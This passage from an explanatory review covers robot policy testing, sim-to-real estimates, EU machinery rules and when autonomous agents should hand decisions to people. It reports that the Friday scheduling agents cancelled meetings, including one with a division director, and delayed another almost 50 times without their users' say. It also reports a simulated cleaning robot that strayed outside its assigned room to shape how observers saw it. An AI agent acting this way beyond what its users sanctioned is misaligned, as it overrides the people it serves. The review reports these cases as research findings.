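Each cell has only 20 trials, so a policy that moved the pen in 19 of them could still fail 22% of the time, by the same kind of 95% bound. The gap between π0.5 and Wall-X in recoveries could easily be due to chance.

The recovery rates are also hard to interpret. Yu and Qiu define a recovery opportunity as any failure event, yet ACT had 53 failed trials and only 31 opportunities. They evidently counted only some failures, so ACT's recovery rate of 2 in 31 is not its chance of recovering from an arbitrary mistake.

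The record of what went wrong is more useful to a tester than the totals. Yu and Qiu sorted failures into unstable grasps, repeated movements that made no progress, poor alignment and "state mismatch", in which the robot carries on as if an earlier step had worked, for instance by continuing a transport movement after dropping the object. They meant to assign one main type to each failed trial, but the counts overlap heavily. Of π0.5's 35 failures, 32 involved an unstable grasp, 32 involved repetition and 16 involved a state mismatch. The counts therefore show which problems occurred in failed trials, but not which came first.

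Colour sorting shows how such a record can redirect testing. The task was meant to test whether a policy can pick out the object named in the instruction, and all four policies seem unable to, judging by success rates alone. But π0.5 had an unstable grasp in all 18 of its failures and a state mismatch in only 5. The next test should probably use blocks that are easier to grip. If the success rate rises sharply, the policy was identifying the pink block but failing to hold it. If it doesn't, the testers can examine more closely how the policy uses the instruction.

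In this study, only the people learned from the errors. Yu and Qiu did not retrain the policies on these failures, though they propose training that rewards recovery.

*Practice Is Not Free* (2026) measures the drawbacks of letting a robot keep practising without a person resetting the scene. A robot handling cubes succeeded on 79% of its attempts and spent 27% of its working time on failed ones. A more cautious rule, which stopped the robot for help after repeated failures, led to slightly fewer successes (1.05 a minute, against 1.20 without it) and doubled the number of interventions per success. The rule had little to prevent, because the robot never failed more than twice in a row without it.

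Most of the human effort under the cautious rule was spent on cubes the robot had knocked out of reach, which happens under either rule, so a raised edge around the table might save more time than a limit on retries. The comparison between the rules is weak because there were only five sessions, one of which included a repair of over two minutes.

### Simulation, supervised trials and limited deployment

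A simulator is the safest place to let a robot err, because nothing breaks. But it includes only the causes that people built into it, and a robot may perform better or worse there than in a real room.

*Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) examines whether combining a few real trials with many simulated ones can give a valid estimate of real performance. One way is to run some setups both in simulation and in reality, then correct for the difference. Suppose a robot succeeds in 90% of 1,000 simulated runs. In 50 setups that testers also try in reality, it succeeds 92% of the time in simulation and 80% in reality. Subtracting this 12-point gap from 90% gives a corrected estimate of 78%.

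Simulated trials help most when the robot fails in the same setups in simulation as in reality, because the gap between simulated and real outcomes then varies little and a few real trials are enough to measure it. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* reports that the method saves up to a quarter of the real trials when simulated and real outcomes are closely correlated, and none when the correlation is near zero. Since even the largest saving is modest, simulation seems better suited to finding candidate failures than to replacing trials on the robot.

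Supervised trials expose the robot to real friction, light and clutter, with someone ready to stop it. That person also affects the data, as happened when MIND's operator cut failing attempts short. Stopping an attempt early can make the test safer, but it can also limit what researchers learn about the failure they want to prevent.

Limited deployment exposes a system to conditions that nobody thought to test. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a research group in which each member had a software agent called Friday that rescheduled meetings, ordered lunch and volunteered its user to give talks. An early version learned its user's preferences from examples and did well in initial tests. Once it ran around the clock, one agent cancelled a meeting with the division director because it had generalised too far from its examples. Another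 delayed a single meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time. It was applying a learned rule correctly, but the rule didn't account for the people waiting.

These mistakes were embarrassing but reversible, unlike many robot mistakes. The trial-count bound gives a rough way to decide when to move from one stage to the next. After 20 clean trials, a further 100 deliveries under the same conditions could include about 14 failures, compared with about one after 300 clean trials. Fourteen late parcels may be acceptable while learning how the robot behaves in a working building. But a robot that could collide with a person needs a physical limit, such as a low speed, in addition to a good record, because even one collision is unacceptable.

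### What EU rules require of working robots

The EU regulates delivery robots and industrial arms mainly as machinery, under *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2026). According to a summary by CEMA, which represents makers of farm machinery, the regulation requires an autonomous mobile machine to send information and alerts to a supervisor, who can stop it, restart it or bring it to a safe position. The machine also has to travel safely within a defined area, using either physical borders or obstacle detection. If its behaviour can evolve by itself, the maker's risk assessment has to cover its later behaviour.

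A European Parliament summary lists the products that an outside body must assess before sale, including safety components that use machine learning and whose behaviour evolves. A learned system that decides when to brake for people could fall into that category, but a learned policy for packing snacks would not qualify just because it learns.

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* changed how the EU's AI Act applies to machinery. The Act no longer applies directly to products under the machinery rules, according to SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms*. Instead, the European Commission can add safety requirements for high-risk AI to those rules. Until it does, manufacturers may rely on relevant standards adopted under the AI Act, according to EUROGIP.

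Pala (2026) also reports, in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations*, that the Act's requirements for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028, and that countries have until August 2027 to set up regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised environments for testing new AI. Since machinery is now outside the Act's direct scope, neither date determines what the maker of a delivery robot has to do.

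The supervisor's powers are a sensible minimum, and they can be used without understanding the robot. Anyone can press a stop button, but it is harder to know when to press it, and one supervisor may be watching several machines. A robot that can recognise which decisions it should hand to a person would make the supervisor's job easier.

### When to hand a decision to a person

A system with adjustable autonomy changes how much it decides for itself, usually by passing some decisions to a person. Friday's designers first tried simple rules. An agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user would ask and then wait indefinitely, while the other people sat in the meeting room. The designers then had the agent decide alone if it got no answer within five minutes. One agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not answered in time.

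Scerri and colleagues replaced these rules with a calculation that weighs the quality of each party's decision against the cost of waiting for it:

EU = ∫ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

EU is the expected value of a strategy, P(t) is the probability density of a decision at time t, Q(t) is the expected quality of that decision, and W(t) is the loss from waiting until then.

Suppose the delivery robot meets a locked door and can either choose another route or ask a dispatcher. The dispatcher's decision is worth 10 and the robot's own is worth 5. In each minute, the dispatcher has an even chance of answering. Waiting costs 1 in total after one minute, 3 after two, 7 after three, and so on up to 63 after six, where it levels off. Asking for two minutes and then deciding alone gives:

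0.5 × (10 − 1) + 0.25 × (10 − 3) + 0.25 × (5 − 3) = 6.75

| Strategy | Expected value |
| --- | --- |
| Decide alone at once | 5.00 |
| Ask, and wait however long it takes | 4.00 |
| Ask, then decide alone after two minutes | 6.75 |
| Ask for two minutes, announce a delay, ask for two more, then decide alone | 6.94 |

Waiting indefinitely for the dispatcher is worse than never asking, even though the dispatcher makes better decisions. After one minute, waiting another minute loses 2 and has an even chance of gaining 5, so the robot should keep waiting. After two minutes, waiting another minute loses 4, so the robot should take the decision back.

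The last strategy works because the robot can change the situation as well as who decides. Telling the recipient to expect the parcel later costs 1 in this example, but it delays the growth of the waiting costs by two minutes and gives the dispatcher more time. Scerri and colleagues simulated random teams and found that the best strategy transferred control more than once in 70% of cases.

Longer sequences aren't always better. If the penalty for waiting grows steadily and the chance of an answer stays the same, a system that was right to ask should keep waiting. Higher stakes don't always lead to more questions either. When Scerri and colleagues increased the penalty for rescheduling a meeting, Friday asked its user more often at first and then less often, because at very high penalties it could rule out rescheduling without asking.

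With the new method, the agents monitored nearly 700 meetings over seven months and repeated none of the serious mistakes. This is fairly good evidence that the calculation works in an office. But some users began to arrive a minute or two early, in case their agent decided they were late and delayed the meeting. People had started to adapt to the agents, a drawback the formula doesn't account for.

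Few users could have followed the full policy, which covered 2,800 possible states for each meeting. They controlled it with short rules, such as a ban on moving meetings to lunchtime or on acting without asking during the last five minutes. The planner treated these rules as absolute and also avoided steps that could lead to a situation where they ruled out every action. Users can similarly influence an active inference robot through its priors, and engineers can steer a VLA model's activations, but neither method offers the same guarantee about what the robot will do.

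Applying the method to robots raises a problem that doesn't arise with calendars, because a robot can't always stop immediately to wait for an answer. A delivery robot can wait by the door, but a car changing lanes has to finish the manoeuvre or back out first. The person also has to understand the situation quickly, so a request for help should include the context of the problem, as the results of Das and colleagues suggest.

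### Balancing assistance against intelligibility

Control can also shift between a person and software from one second to the next, as when an operator steers a robot arm and software helps with the difficult parts. The more the software takes over, the less the arm's movements match what the operator asked for. *Making Robot Behaviors Automatically Transparent* (Walker, 2025), a University of Washington dissertation, makes this balance a setting that a designer can adjust.

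The operator points the gripper at an object, and the program does the rest in four steps:

1. It finds where a line from the gripper meets the object's surface.
2. It places an imaginary grasp at that point, at right angles to the surface.
3. It checks thousands of slightly shifted and rotated grasps in a small region around it, and discards any that would cause a collision.
4. It shows the nearest remaining grasp as a "ghost" gripper. The operator holds down a button to accept it, or points somewhere else.

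A small region keeps the ghost close to where the operator pointed, but the program may miss a better grasp just outside it. Enlarging the region lets the program find better grasps, but the ghost may then jump when the operator's hand barely moves.

Walker tested the method with 20 people, who used a simulated arm to pull coloured blocks out of a pile and stack them. Each person worked without help, with the pointing method, and with an older method that guesses the target from the arm's recent movements. Participants gave ratings on seven-point scales, but rated their control and understanding only for the two kinds of help.

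| | No help | Guessing the target | Pointing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed grasps | 4.22 | 2.48 | 1.13 |
| Workload | 4.33 | 3.77 | 3.42 |
| Sense of control over suggestions | | 3.44 | 4.70 |
| Understanding of suggestions | | 4.29 | 4.62 |

Pointing led to fewer failed grasps than the other two conditions and gave people a clearly stronger sense of control than guessing did. The difference in understanding could be due to chance (p = 0.40). People may therefore feel more in control of a system without understanding it any better, which matters if they have to work out why it failed.

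The region was always a disc two centimetres across. The study shows that this size works well but not how much a larger region would reduce intelligibility, so a designer would have to find that out for each task.

Another experiment in the dissertation suggests that such settings may clearly change a robot's behavior but give observers the wrong impression. Walker let a simulated cleaning robot take increasingly inefficient routes to shape what observers thought of it. The routes intended to make it look more competent added cleaning outside the assigned room. Observers mostly judged the most extreme of these routes to be the least competent, and some thought the robot was lost.

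### Whether understanding has to cost capability

So far, robots that people can understand have seemed to do less. Some researchers reject this trade-off for important decisions. In *Explaining in Time*, Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz (2021) cite Rudin's 2019 argument for replacing black-box systems with models whose decisions people can inspect, such as decision trees. They also cite Robbins, who argues that a black box should not make any decision that would be unacceptable without a factual explanation.

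Arnold and colleagues apply this to social robots. They think a robot's explanation should describe how it actually operates, including its goals and the norms it follows, and that an approximation added afterwards is inadequate. Their example is a robot patrolling a boardwalk near Los Angeles. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to try to call the police. This didn't work, and the robot kept patrolling and advising people not to litter. If it could have stated its role and limits, it would at least have sent the bystander elsewhere sooner.

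They accept that explanation matters less in some settings. A chess program's moves are just as good if nobody can explain them. So their case depends on how much harm a wrong or unexplained action would do, and it does not by itself show that an understandable robot can do as much as an opaque one.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (Albinhassan, Russo and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on that question from simulated household tasks, such as cooling an object in the fridge and then putting it away. The agent's vision-language model first explores the rooms and records facts in a readable form, for instance that the apple is inside the fridge. A language model then writes a plan, while formal rules block any action whose conditions don't hold, and a search compares where different plans lead.

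The table compares this agent with models that choose the next action directly from each image. VirtualHome and ALFWorld are household simulators.

| Agent | VirtualHome | ALFWorld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neurosymbolic, 4 billion parameters | 94.5% | 90.3% |
| Neurosymbolic, 27 billion parameters | 99.0% | 95.5% |
| Direct, 27 billion parameters | 62.5% | 26.9% |
| Direct, Gemini 3 Flash | 91.0% | 50.8% |

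The more readable agent was also more capable, and a small model with rules beat a much larger one without them. In ALFWorld, where the plans are longer, the large model succeeded on 95.5% of tasks with both rules and search, 32.3% with only rules, and 29.2% with only search.

Most of the remaining failures were perception errors. On about 2.3% of VirtualHome tasks and 4.5% of ALFWorld tasks, the agent missed an object or recorded it in the wrong place. Only 1% of ALFWorld tasks failed after the agent had recorded a usable set of facts. A typical miss was a fork that blended into the tabletop. A tester could follow up on these failures by trying small objects, low contrast and greater distances.

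The comparison favours the neurosymbolic agent. Its designers supplied the rules for every action, and its goals came from the benchmark's own symbolic labels, while the direct models had to learn from experience which actions were possible. Gemini 3 Flash still solved 91% of the VirtualHome tasks, so a strong learned policy can come close when the tasks are short. The neurosymbolic agent commits to a single version of the facts before it plans, so it can't report that it was only 69% sure of a particular fact. Anyone can check that its plan is valid, but its reason for choosing that plan over another valid one lies partly in the language model's preferences.

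The largest gap is below the level of the plan. In these simulators, "pick up the fork" is a single action that works if its conditions hold. On the SO-101, picking things up caused most of the trouble. Wall-X put a pen into a holder in 80% of its trials using movements learned from demonstrations, and nobody has written readable rules for gripping that can do the same on a loose, jittery arm. For the foreseeable future, a capable household robot will probably combine a readable plan with learned perception and movement. It can then explain faithfully why it went to the table, but much less faithfully why the fork slipped.

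Testing can also show that a robot's architecture is more complicated than it needs to be. Scerri and colleagues used their general planner to decide when Friday should stop collecting offers to give a talk. After months of use, they realised that conditions hardly changed from one talk to the next, and replaced the planner with three lines of code that waited for a person and then decided. In the logs of three past talks, the planner had stopped with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time remaining. The three lines of code would have stopped with 26%, 20% and 23% remaining.
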